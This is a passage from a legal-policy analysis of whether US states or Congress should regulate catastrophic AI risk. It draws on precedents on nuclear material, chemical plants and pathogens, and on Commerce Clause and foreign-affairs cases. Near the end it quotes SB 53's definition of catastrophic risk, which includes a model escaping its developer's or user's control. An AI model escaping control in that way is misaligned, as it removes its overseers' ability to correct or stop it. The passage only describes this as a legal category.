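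### Correcting spillovers

States can keep the decision even when there are spillovers. Oates's remedy for a state that does too little is a *matching grant*, in which the national government pays part of the cost. If Congress paid 88 per cent of the cost of California's imaginary testing laboratory, the state's bill would fall from 20 to 2.4. California would then build it, because its own benefit of 12 would exceed its bill.

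A federal floor also deals with states that regulate too little, but neither a floor nor a grant stops a state from regulating too much. Congress needs a ceiling, or a ban on one kind of state rule, to do that.

Economists also disagree about how much spillovers favour central control. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, in *Fiscal Federalism in the 21st Century*, describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local decisions are better when spillovers are weak and central decisions are better when spillovers are strong. They also describe models in which local governments reach efficient results despite spillovers, though they regard these as unusual. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that stronger spillovers can narrow the advantage of central control if local governments would have spent more in the first place.

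All these comparisons assume that the central government will act. If Congress passes nothing, the alternative to a state's rule may be no rule. In that case, a state rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 20 leaves the country 80 better off, even if Congress could have designed a better one. If a rule with the same benefits costs 150, the country is 50 worse off and Congress has good reason to override it.

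Because of spillovers, a state looking after its own residents can choose badly for everyone else, which gives Congress a reason to correct it. It doesn't follow that the state has nothing at stake or should wait for Congress. In an *NYU Law Review* article, Esty argues that how governments regulate generally matters much more than which level does it. For AI, that seems right about a duty to publish safety tests, which burdens outsiders little and gives them useful information. It is less convincing about a power to delay a model, because one state would then be making a large and uncertain trade-off for people who cannot vote there.

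## How American law divides authority over pathogens, chemicals and radioactive material

The United States regulated the materials behind these weapons long before anyone worried about AI. States still do a great deal about plutonium, chlorine and smallpox, even though the dangers cross state lines. Congress has divided the work between the national government and the states differently for each kind of material.

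### Radioactive material

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build reactors under federal licences. In its findings, which are in Title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*), Congress cited the need for protection against "possible interstate damage" from nuclear plants as a reason to treat the plants as part of interstate commerce, which it can regulate.

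The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and sets their safety rules, and states may not add their own. Minnesota tried to regulate radioactive waste discharged from nuclear plants, but lost in the federal courts in the early 1970s. This is *field preemption*, in which federal law occupies a whole subject and any state rule on it is invalid, even if a company could obey both. Congress can reopen part of a field to the states, as it did in 1977 when it allowed them to regulate radioactive air pollution from nuclear plants.

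States regulate most uses of radioactive material in smaller amounts. Since 1959 federal regulators have been able to sign agreements that give a state authority over radioactive sources in places such as hospitals, factories and universities. Connecticut became the 40th state to sign one in September 2025. The NRC transferred 104 licences to the state but kept control of its two working reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (2025). The NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) shows that states were responsible for 14,916 (89 per cent) of the country's 16,740 licences in March 2026.

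These smaller sources are the most likely ingredients of a dirty bomb. The radioactive source at Goiânia came from a radiotherapy clinic, and California officials would license a similar clinic in Los Angeles. So in most of the country, a state agency already does the everyday work of keeping such material safe. But the NRC must find a state's programme adequate and compatible with federal rules before it signs an agreement giving the state this authority, and it can later take the authority back.

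### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a working method of disposing of their most dangerous waste. Two electricity companies challenged the ban, and in *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal government controls nuclear safety, while states decide whether they need a new plant, whether it makes economic sense and where it may go. A state could therefore stop new reactors because they might be a bad investment, but not because it thought they were unsafe.

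California said it had banned new nuclear plants for economic reasons. Without a permanent place for the waste, storage at the reactors could fill up, and the companies might face unpredictable costs or have to shut plants down. There was some reason to doubt this explanation, because legislators had passed the ban as an alternative to a ballot proposal that was explicitly about harm to California's land and people. The Court accepted the explanation anyway, reasoning that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons and that California could have blocked each plant on economic grounds without the ban.

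Motive mattered because the act preserves state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". A court could therefore uphold one ban and strike down an identical one that a state had passed for a different reason. This gives legislators an incentive not to mention safety, even when it is their main concern.

A state law can also be invalid because of its effects. The test is whether it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety, a phrase the Justice Department quoted in a brief against Utah's attempt to keep out used reactor fuel. The test comes from a 1990 case in which a woman lost her job after reporting safety violations at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina and sued for emotional distress under state law. The Court allowed her suit even though only the federal government can set nuclear safety rules, which is encouraging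 for state laws that protect AI employees who report dangers.

The second major case was about compensation. In November 1974 Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was found to have plutonium on her body on three consecutive days. Inspectors also found it in her flat. She died the following week in a car crash that the Court described as unrelated, and her father sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee, under Oklahoma law. The jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

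Kerr-McGee argued that the award amounted to safety regulation, because a company that fears a huge award will change how it runs its plant. There was also evidence that the company had followed most federal rules. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal safety law did not bar the award. Congress had barred states from regulating nuclear safety because it doubted their expertise, but it had given injured people no federal remedy to replace a state lawsuit.

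Congress had also assumed that such lawsuits would continue. Companies feared that lawsuits under state law could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress limited the total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, of which private insurance would cover up to $60 million and the government the rest. The Court admitted a tension between exclusive federal safety rules and state damages, but said that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. Congress has since raised the limit, made the industry pay most of the compensation and let federal courts hear the claims, but state law still supplies many of the rules for deciding them.

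The most recent of the three cases concerned the largest known uranium deposit in the country, 119 million pounds of ore in southern Virginia. The state had banned uranium mining since the 1980s. A company that wanted to mine the ore argued that Virginia was really worried about radiation from the later stages, when a mill extracts the uranium and leaves radioactive waste. The NRC regulates those stages, but its authority begins only after the ore leaves the ground.

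Virginia won *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three, but the six disagreed about how to treat the state's motive. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of them, thought courts should generally look at what a state did, not why. He warned that otherwise lawyers might question legislators under oath, and judges might uphold a law in one state and strike down the same law in another. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought this went too far and saw no need to ask about motive here, because Congress had left mining on private land to the states. The three dissenters would not have let a state regulate mining as an indirect way to control the safety of milling and waste. Hammond (2019) observes in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted* that the Court gave no clear answer on the role of a state's purpose.

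Together, the cases allow states to decide whether they want a reactor, forbid an activity that comes before the federally regulated stages, and let injured people sue. But a state that thinks the NRC's reactor standards are too weak cannot set stricter ones.

### Chemicals

Congress took much less authority from the states when it regulated security at chemical plants. New Jersey, which has many plants close to crowded towns, set its own security standards in 2005. The federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme followed in 2007. Sites that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department decided which sites were high-risk, and those sites had to write a security plan and accept inspections.

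The department at first suggested that its rules might override stricter state ones. Before the end of 2007, Congress added a clause that let states and cities adopt stricter security rules unless these actually conflicted with the federal programme. This was close to floor preemption, and it suited the subject because a company could meet different security rules at different sites. If New Jersey required a higher fence around a chlorine tank, the company could build one there without changing its sites in Texas.

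Congress never made the programme permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and it expired on 28 July. The department could no longer require security plans, inspect sites under the programme or check workers' names against its list of suspected terrorists. Two years later Congress had still not revived the programme. Federal rules on accidental releases remained, but they were not designed mainly to stop terrorists.

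The lapse shows a practical advantage of letting states go further than federal law. A state with its own security rules could keep enforcing them after July 2023, while a state that had relied on the federal programme had no such rules unless it passed new ones. If Congress had permanently banned state rules when it created the programme, no state could have filled the gap.

Federal law also makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon, and *Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned how far that law applies to ordinary crime. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and front doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under that law, which implements the Chemical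 Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction under that statute. Six justices reasoned that, because states have traditionally punished assaults, Congress would have said so more clearly if it had wanted to make a local assault a chemical-weapons crime. The other three thought that the statute covered what Bond had done but that the Constitution did not allow it to.

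The Court said that the federal government may still prosecute terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering. A person who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning like Bond's would therefore ordinarily face state charges, while someone who planned a sarin attack could face federal charges too. *Bond* makes courts less ready to treat local crime as a federal matter, but it does not give states exclusive control over chemical weapons. States can still prosecute an attacker for murder.

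### Pathogens

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for how he had ordered them. Congress soon called for controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters it extended the controls to possession. Laboratories that work with pathogens and toxins on a federal list must now register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, accept inspections and submit their staff to security checks.

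Local governments can still add requirements. Boston requires laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens to get a permit from its health commission. Boston University needed approval from both the city and the federal government before it could start such work at its high-security laboratory, which is in a crowded neighbourhood. The city has therefore been able to regulate a local danger despite the federal list, even though an escaped virus might spread far beyond Boston.

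States have more authority once people begin to fall ill. In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a state law to require vaccination. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement as a reasonable use of the state's police power. The Court said that the state was responsible, in the first instance, for protecting its people's health.

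Smallpox spreads easily and could have reached every state, so *Jacobson* is good evidence that a shared danger can give one state its own reason to act. It is weaker evidence that a state may regulate an AI developer elsewhere, because the Cambridge rule applied only to people in Cambridge. The Court also warned that it would not accept arbitrary or oppressive health measures. In 2020 it blocked New York's strict limits on attendance at religious services during the Covid-19 pandemic.

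The CDC can quarantine travellers and act to stop diseases from crossing state lines, but it has no general power to run the country during an epidemic. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the CDC's nationwide pause on evictions. Congress had authorised measures such as inspection, fumigation and pest control, and the Court did not think that authority extended to relations between landlords and tenants.

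### Synthetic DNA

An attacker may not need to obtain a listed virus from a laboratory, because companies make pieces of DNA to order and a skilled person can build some viruses from them. Many large suppliers voluntarily compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

In 2024 the White House published a framework under which scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His AI Action Plan, published that July, again proposed making screening a condition of federal research funding.

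A condition on federal grants does not bind private buyers who take no federal money, and it does not stop a state from passing its own screening law. But DNA suppliers ship across the country, so a state that regulated them would face a milder version of the problem it faces with AI. An attacker could avoid a law that covered only deliveries within the state by collecting the DNA in a neighboring state. A law that covered every order filled by a local company would set a rule for customers in other states.

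### Who makes the rules, who responds and who pays

| | Radioactive material | Chemicals | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security rules | The NRC for reactors; states for most smaller sources, on federal terms | Federal rules on accidents, with state and local rules; the federal security programme lapsed in 2023 | Federal agencies for listed agents; some local permits |
| Emergency response | The plant's operator and state and local services, with federal help | Mainly local services, with state and federal help | Mainly state and local health departments, with help from the CDC |
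| Compensation | For a reactor accident, mostly an industry-funded scheme under a federal limit; otherwise usually state law | Usually whoever was at fault, under state law | Often nobody, unless a careless organisation is liable or Congress pays |

Federal authority is strongest over the design and operation of reactors, where the federal government has the most expertise. The states do most of the emergency response for all three materials, and courts decide many of the compensation claims under state law. This division is hard to reconcile with the idea that a danger becomes an exclusively federal matter once it can cross a state line.

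Responsibility for emergencies can even give a state influence over safety. New York had no authority to declare the Shoreham reactor on Long Island unsafe, but in the 1980s the state and Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation planning for the plant, which cost more than $5 billion. By the time the NRC gave it a full licence in 1989, its owner had agreed with the state to close it, and it never went into commercial service.

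### From materials to AI models

All of these arrangements depend partly on the material having a physical location. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. An inspector could also visit an AI developer's office and check how the company tests its models and protects their weights. But once a developer releases a model's weights openly, people can keep copies in many places, so there is no single site to guard.

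Congress could easily draft a version of the agreements on radioactive sources for AI, setting standards for developers and letting qualified state agencies enforce them. But the nuclear agreements are useful because thousands of hospitals and factories need licences, and state inspectors are closer to them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so dividing them among 40 state agencies would save little travel and might spread scarce experts thinly. The arrangement could still work in a few states with many developers, such as California.

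A federal minimum that states can exceed, as in chemical regulation, suits a duty to file an extra safety report better than a rule that delays a model everywhere, because the extra report resembles New Jersey's higher fence. If a chemical plant moves from New Jersey to Texas, the people who lived beside it become safer, but people don't become safer when an AI developer leaves their state.

The list of dangerous pathogens is an even less exact match. It is clear whether a laboratory has a listed virus, but the same general-purpose model can help with medicine or with a weapon. Screening DNA orders is closer to an AI company refusing dangerous requests, because in both cases the company can see what a customer wants before supplying it. Neither safeguard works if the customer can turn to a supplier that does not check, or make the product at home, and open-weight models make that easier.

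State damages law may carry over best to AI, because it does not require the dangerous activity to be in the state where people are hurt. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, was the first person to die from the anthrax letters. His widow sued the federal government and a private laboratory, claiming that poor security had let somebody take the anthrax. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory handling such materials owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent them from being taken. The FBI traced the spores to an Army laboratory in Maryland, and the federal government later settled for $2.5 million. Florida's law (state D in the opening example) therefore helped decide what a laboratory in Maryland (state A) owed Florida's residents.

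It would be harder to prove that an AI system contributed to a harm. Kerr-McGee agreed that the plutonium in Silkwood's apartment came from its plant, and scientists could compare the anthrax spores with laboratory samples, but examining a virus would not reveal whether a chatbot had explained how to grow it.

If Congress took over regulation of "AI safety" without defining the term, courts might have to ask, as in the nuclear cases, whether a state law was really about safety or about something else, such as consumer protection. California would have trouble claiming another purpose for SB 53, because its legislators wrote catastrophic risk into the text. Congress could avoid much of this inquiry by listing the duties that states may not impose, whatever a state's reasons. Bullock notes that even the Atomic Energy Act left many state laws on nuclear plants standing.

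Until Congress does something like this, the federal laws on weapons and materials probably do not preempt most state AI laws. Training a model comes well before anyone handles a pathogen, just as mining uranium comes before milling it. Under Justice Ginsburg's reasoning about Virginia's ban on uranium mining, federal control of a later stage does not by itself stop a state from regulating an earlier one. The Constitution limits state laws in other ways, even when Congress has not acted.

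## Constitutional limits on American state laws about catastrophic AI risk

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the *dormant Commerce Clause*. Congress can exempt state laws from the limit by authorising them.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, divide the doctrine into three parts. Both work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In plain terms, a court would ask:

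1. Does the law discriminate against companies from other states?
2. Does it control business that takes place entirely outside the state?
3. Does it burden interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state?

A state that exempted its own developers from a safety rule, or made every company test its models in a local laboratory, would almost certainly lose in court for discriminating against out-of-state businesses. California and New York apply their laws to local and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would have to argue that the laws control business outside those states or burden interstate commerce too heavily.

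The test for excessive burden comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would show their origin. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". "Putative" means supposed, so the state does not have to prove the benefits beyond doubt. Because the burden must be "clearly" excessive, a law can stand even if its burden seems somewhat greater than its benefits.

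### How the justices divided over pork

The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the costs fell mostly on farmers in other states. One estimate put the cost increase at 9.2 per cent, or $290 million to $348 million in all.

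All nine justices rejected the farmers' broadest argument, that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. They divided over the *Pike* test:

| Justices | Could the burden be substantial? | Can judges weigh it against this kind of benefit? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
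| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the law |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for weighing |

Only four justices found the burden too small, not a majority as Perault and Ramaswamy write. Five thought it could be substantial, and six thought judges could weigh it. The farmers lost because Justice Barrett did not think a court could compare dollars with the moral value of treating pigs well. A developer with good evidence of high costs could therefore still bring a serious claim. The comparison might also be easier for a court to make, because government economists routinely put a money value on lives saved.

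### Sales in other states

The pork ban applied to meat sold in California. A law that applied to sales in other states would be harder to defend. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled against the state's limit on drug prices in a case against its attorney general, Keith Ellison. The limit covered a manufacturer's sale to a wholesaler in another state if a Minnesotan eventually bought the drug. The court objected to the "specific impermissible extraterritorial effect" of controlling prices in deals outside Minnesota, according to Perault and Ramaswamy.

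That ruling does not bind federal courts in California or New York, and some commentators think a state's control of conduct outside its borders is now only one factor in the *Pike* test. But in a footnote to the pork decision, the Supreme Court distinguished California's ban from a law that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions" by people with no connection to the state, and it did not say that a state could pass such a law.

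In the opening example, state D probably could not fine the developer in A for its sale to the man in B if the developer did no business in D. D would have a much stronger case if the developer also sold to people in D. State A is the least exposed to a constitutional challenge because the training happens inside its borders. California is in the same position with many developers.

New York's position is less secure. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that its act could apply to a developer in Washington state that has no New York customers, if another company builds a product on the developer's model and offers it in New York. The developer might be liable even if it had forbidden anyone to use the model in New York, and it could not enforce that ban if the model were open-weight. A court could avoid most of this problem by applying the act only to developers that knowingly do business in the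 state.

### Requiring a published plan

Suppose a state requires frontier developers that do business there to publish a plan for preventing CBRN misuse. The law would treat all developers alike and would cover only companies with a connection to the state. Perault and Ramaswamy object that such a law makes a company in Seattle or Austin disclose policies that people there wrote and carry out. But California's pork ban also depended on what farmers did in other states.

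The burden would be light because a company can write one plan and use it everywhere, even though, as Perault and Ramaswamy point out, it cannot write a plan about the risks in one state alone. They worry most about start-ups that have no lawyers or compliance staff. That is a fair objection to some of the bills they discuss, but few start-ups train models large enough to meet the computing threshold in California and New York.

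Critics have a stronger argument about the law's benefits. A plan does nothing unless someone acts on it, and they argue that a malicious developer could meet the planning requirements and still sell dangerous technology. A plan may still help, because outside experts can look for gaps in it and officials can check whether the company follows it. There is little evidence about how much these plans improve safety, but a law with a light burden needs only a modest benefit to pass the *Pike* test, so this one would probably survive.

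The First Amendment's protection of free speech may be a bigger obstacle. Governments can usually make companies disclose plain facts about what they sell, but have much less power to make them express opinions on disputed questions. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on this distinction to challenge a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The company argued that evaluating a risk and choosing how to reduce it are matters of judgement, so Colorado could not make it publish its methods. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish a CBRN plan. The state would answer that it only wants the company to describe what it does, whatever the company thinks about the danger.

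### Requiring changes to training

Frazier's contrast between separate pens and separate models matters most when a state tells developers how to train their models, for example by making them leave certain virology papers out of the training data. The strictest state could then end up setting the rules for the whole industry. xAI similarly complained that Colorado's law would force it to change its products nationwide and perhaps retrain Grok, its main model.

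Perault and Ramaswamy add that the Supreme Court was less troubled by the costs to farmers because the farmers could pass some of them on to customers. A company that gives its model away has no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might treat free access as just one way of doing business, and the Constitution does not protect particular ways of doing business.

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes the opposite case about online services in general. In the early years of the internet, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because websites could not tell which of their visitors were in New York. Companies can now identify a user's location and turn features on or off state by state. In 2025, the Supreme Court acknowledged how much the internet had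 changed when it upheld a Texas law that makes some pornography sites check visitors' ages. That was a free-speech case, but the same reasoning could weaken complaints that state AI laws burden the whole country.

This seems right about filters and account checks, which a company adds to a finished model. It is much less convincing about *pretraining*, the long and expensive phase in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. *Fine-tuning*, the further training that follows, falls in between, since a large developer could probably afford to fine-tune a separate version for California.

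But tailoring a model to one state's rules would do little to stop an epidemic, since an attacker could use a less restricted version in another state. The state's lawyers can argue that companies need to comply only inside the state, which lowers the burden but removes most of the benefit. If they instead argue that the rule saves lives in the state by making models safer everywhere, they confirm that one state is controlling development for the whole country. A requirement to publish a plan largely avoids this problem because complying costs little even when the requirement applies everywhere.

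### Whether shared protection is a local benefit

Suppose a California rule on AI training would save some lives in every state. California's lawyers would ask the court to count those lives as a "local benefit", and the developer's lawyers would argue that protecting the whole country is a national benefit and therefore a matter for Congress.

California has the better argument about its own residents. Under the *Pike* test, a benefit to the state counts even if other states benefit too. If it didn't, a state could defend a law that saved ten of its residents and nobody else, but not one that saved the same ten and thousands of people elsewhere.

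The Supreme Court has counted benefits that extend beyond a state's borders when upholding that state's law. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), it upheld a ban on plastic milk containers that customers could not return or refill. One of the benefits it counted was saving energy, which also helps people far outside Minnesota. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cited the Massachusetts climate case in saying that states have a legitimate interest in protecting their residents from climate change.

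California probably could not count lives saved in Ohio as a benefit when defending its law in court. *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) concerned an Illinois law that let state officials hold up company takeovers, including some that affected no Illinois shareholders. The Court said that Illinois could protect its own investors but had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders elsewhere. The New York bill's sponsor said it would protect everyone in the country and the world, but a court might refuse to count the benefits outside New York.

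On this reading, a court applying the *Pike* test credits a law only with the state's own share of the benefit but counts the burden on commerce across the country. A nationwide harm therefore gives a state a legitimate reason to regulate, but the test undervalues the resulting law.

### Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 0.3 per cent chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 Americans, which was the median expert's estimate in the 2025 survey for any human-caused epidemic with that many deaths. Suppose also that a published plan would cut the risk by 5 per cent and cost developers $10 million a year, while a training rule would cut it by 20 per cent and cost $2 billion, mostly through delays. The figures for the two rules are invented. The table values each life at $13 million, close to the figure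 the US Department of Transportation has used, and spreads deaths evenly across the population.

| Yearly benefit or cost, $ million | Benefit to the country | Benefit to California | Benefit to Vermont | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | 195 | 23 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Training rule | 780 | 94 | 1.5 | 2,000 |

If a court counts only benefits to the state's own residents, the plan is easily worthwhile for California but costs about 25 times its benefit to Vermont. The same law could then be valid in California and invalid in Vermont just because California has more people. The training rule costs about 21 times its benefit to California. If the court counted benefits to the whole country, the rule would still cost about 2.6 times its benefit, but that might not be "clearly excessive".

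These answers depend heavily on whose forecast the judge believes. In the later survey of 77 people, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The plan would be worth about $400,000 a year to California at the lower figure and about $78 million at the higher one. A judge would probably struggle to choose between these estimates.

Courts have usually avoided such calculations by deferring to legislators on safety, unless the safety benefit seems imaginary. In a 1981 case about Iowa's limits on long trucks, the Supreme Court's lead opinion called the state's safety interest "illusory", and Iowa lost. A developer would try to argue the same about AI laws, and could cite the 2025 laboratory trial, in which beginners with AI models did no better on the main measure than those without them. The state could cite Anthropic's own conclusion that Mythos 5.1 might meaningfully help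 someone with basic training make a known weapon. That would probably show that the danger is not imaginary, but the state would also have to explain how its law reduced it.

*Maine v. Taylor* (1986) may be the most helpful precedent for a cautious state. Maine had banned imports of live baitfish because they might bring parasites or foreign species into its waters. The ban openly discriminated against other states, so Maine had to pass a much stricter test than the one in *Pike*, but it won. The Court accepted that a state may guard against "imperfectly understood environmental risks" even if they eventually prove negligible. However, Maine was controlling what entered the state, and its rule did not change how anyone raised fish for customers elsewhere.

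Frazier notes another reason for deference. The burden of a state safety rule usually falls partly on local businesses, which can press their own legislators to change it. Developers in California can do this, but in a state with no developers, legislators would hear much less about the costs, so a court would have less reason to trust their judgement. Hosting the industry may therefore help California in court, even though Californians are in no more danger than anyone else.

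### The obstruction doctrine

Under what Frazier calls the *obstruction doctrine*, a state law is unconstitutional, without any judicial weighing, if it shuts companies out of a national market, splits up a subject that needs one national rule, or hinders an established federal effort. He draws these tests from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington state had refused to let a man run buses from Seattle to Portland, Oregon, because officials thought the route already had enough transport, and the Supreme Court ruled for him.

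Frazier argues that frontier AI needs one national rule, so New York's act fails his test whether or not Congress has passed a law. If a court agreed, it would not have to decide whether shared protection is a local benefit, or decide which forecast to believe.

The doctrine is his own synthesis of older cases, though, and he admits that each test rests on only a handful of them. In one of the most important, the Arizona train-length case, the Supreme Court considered the law's benefits as well as uniformity, and found that shorter trains did little for safety.

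Frazier's two AI examples also have problems. Against New York's act, he again argues that training separate models is difficult, but the act's publishing and reporting duties do not require separate models. He objects to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, because it would have made access to the state's market depend on rules for work done elsewhere. California's pork ban did the same and survived, so his argument also depends on developers being unable to separate their production as farmers can. That is plausible for a bill as demanding as SB 1047.

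### Foreign affairs and national security

A company could also argue that a state law about weapons of mass destruction interferes with foreign policy, which the Constitution gives mainly to the national government. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court considered an Oregon law that let people in foreign countries inherit property in the state only if their governments met certain conditions. Judges had been using such laws to criticise communist governments. The Court refused to let Oregon apply its law to heirs in East Germany, even though the US government had said it did not object.

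*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) was about a Massachusetts law that discouraged state agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift as relations changed. The Court unanimously held that the state law undermined the president's flexibility.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for AI laws because it concerned disclosure. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The president had signed an agreement with Germany that encouraged insurers to settle claims through an international commission. The Court held 5–4 that California's law interfered with this policy, although the agreement did not mention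 disclosure laws.

These cases probably do not currently threaten a law like SB 53. It applies the same duties to American and Chinese developers and does not punish anyone for dealing with a foreign government. A state that banned all Chinese models because it distrusted China's government would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. *Garamendi* could also threaten disclosure laws if the president agreed with another country on what developers should reveal about dangerous models.

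A president cannot displace state law just by preferring a different policy. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow President Bush's memorandum telling state courts to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice.

A threat to national security does not automatically remove state authority either. In *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), the Court held that Pennsylvania could not prosecute a Communist Party organiser for sedition against the national government, because Congress had taken over the punishment of that crime. The Court added that states could still protect themselves against sabotage and attempted violence. That power fits an epidemic or a gas attack well, because the people of each state would be among the victims.

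### The lawsuits so far

In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, following a presidential order the month before. Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reports that the task force may argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce. Its first case concerned discrimination, not weapons.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect in June 2026, and xAI sued in April. The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, said it could be liable if a clinic in another state used Grok in a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan. It also challenged the law under the *Pike* test, arguing that Colorado's legislators had made no findings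 that AI caused discrimination and that existing laws already prohibited it. SB 53 would be harder to challenge this way because California's legislators included findings about catastrophic risk.

The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) says the court allowed it. The department based its claim on equal protection, not the Commerce Clause, objecting that the law made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

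The court never ruled on the 2024 law's burden on commerce. On 27 April a judge paused enforcement at the request of both sides (Colorado Politics, *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026), who had told the court that legislators might change the law before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). The legislature then replaced the law with a version that dropped many of the disputed provisions (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*), so the court might have little or nothing left to decide.

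xAI has also challenged a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to block that law, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The outcome may affect safety laws, since they too rely on disclosure.

In July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, this time only on free-speech grounds. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that in September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed.

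None of these laws is about catastrophic risk. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on SB 53 or New York's act. One possible reason is that compliance costs the largest developers fairly little, so they have little to gain by suing.

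## State statutes and federal bills on catastrophic AI risk

No court has yet ruled on a state law about catastrophic AI risk, so the laws and bills themselves are the clearest evidence of how lawmakers see a state's interest. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. The president and members of Congress have proposed several ways to limit or replace them.

### The three state laws

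California's legislature first tried to set a safety standard for AI models. Under an early version of SB 1047, developers had to provide reasonable assurance that their models could not cause certain catastrophes. Legislators softened this to a duty of reasonable care before they passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened the experts who wrote the California report on frontier AI, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn that advice into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

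Under SB 53 (full text in AGORA), a model can create a catastrophic risk by giving someone "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage apply to all three, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

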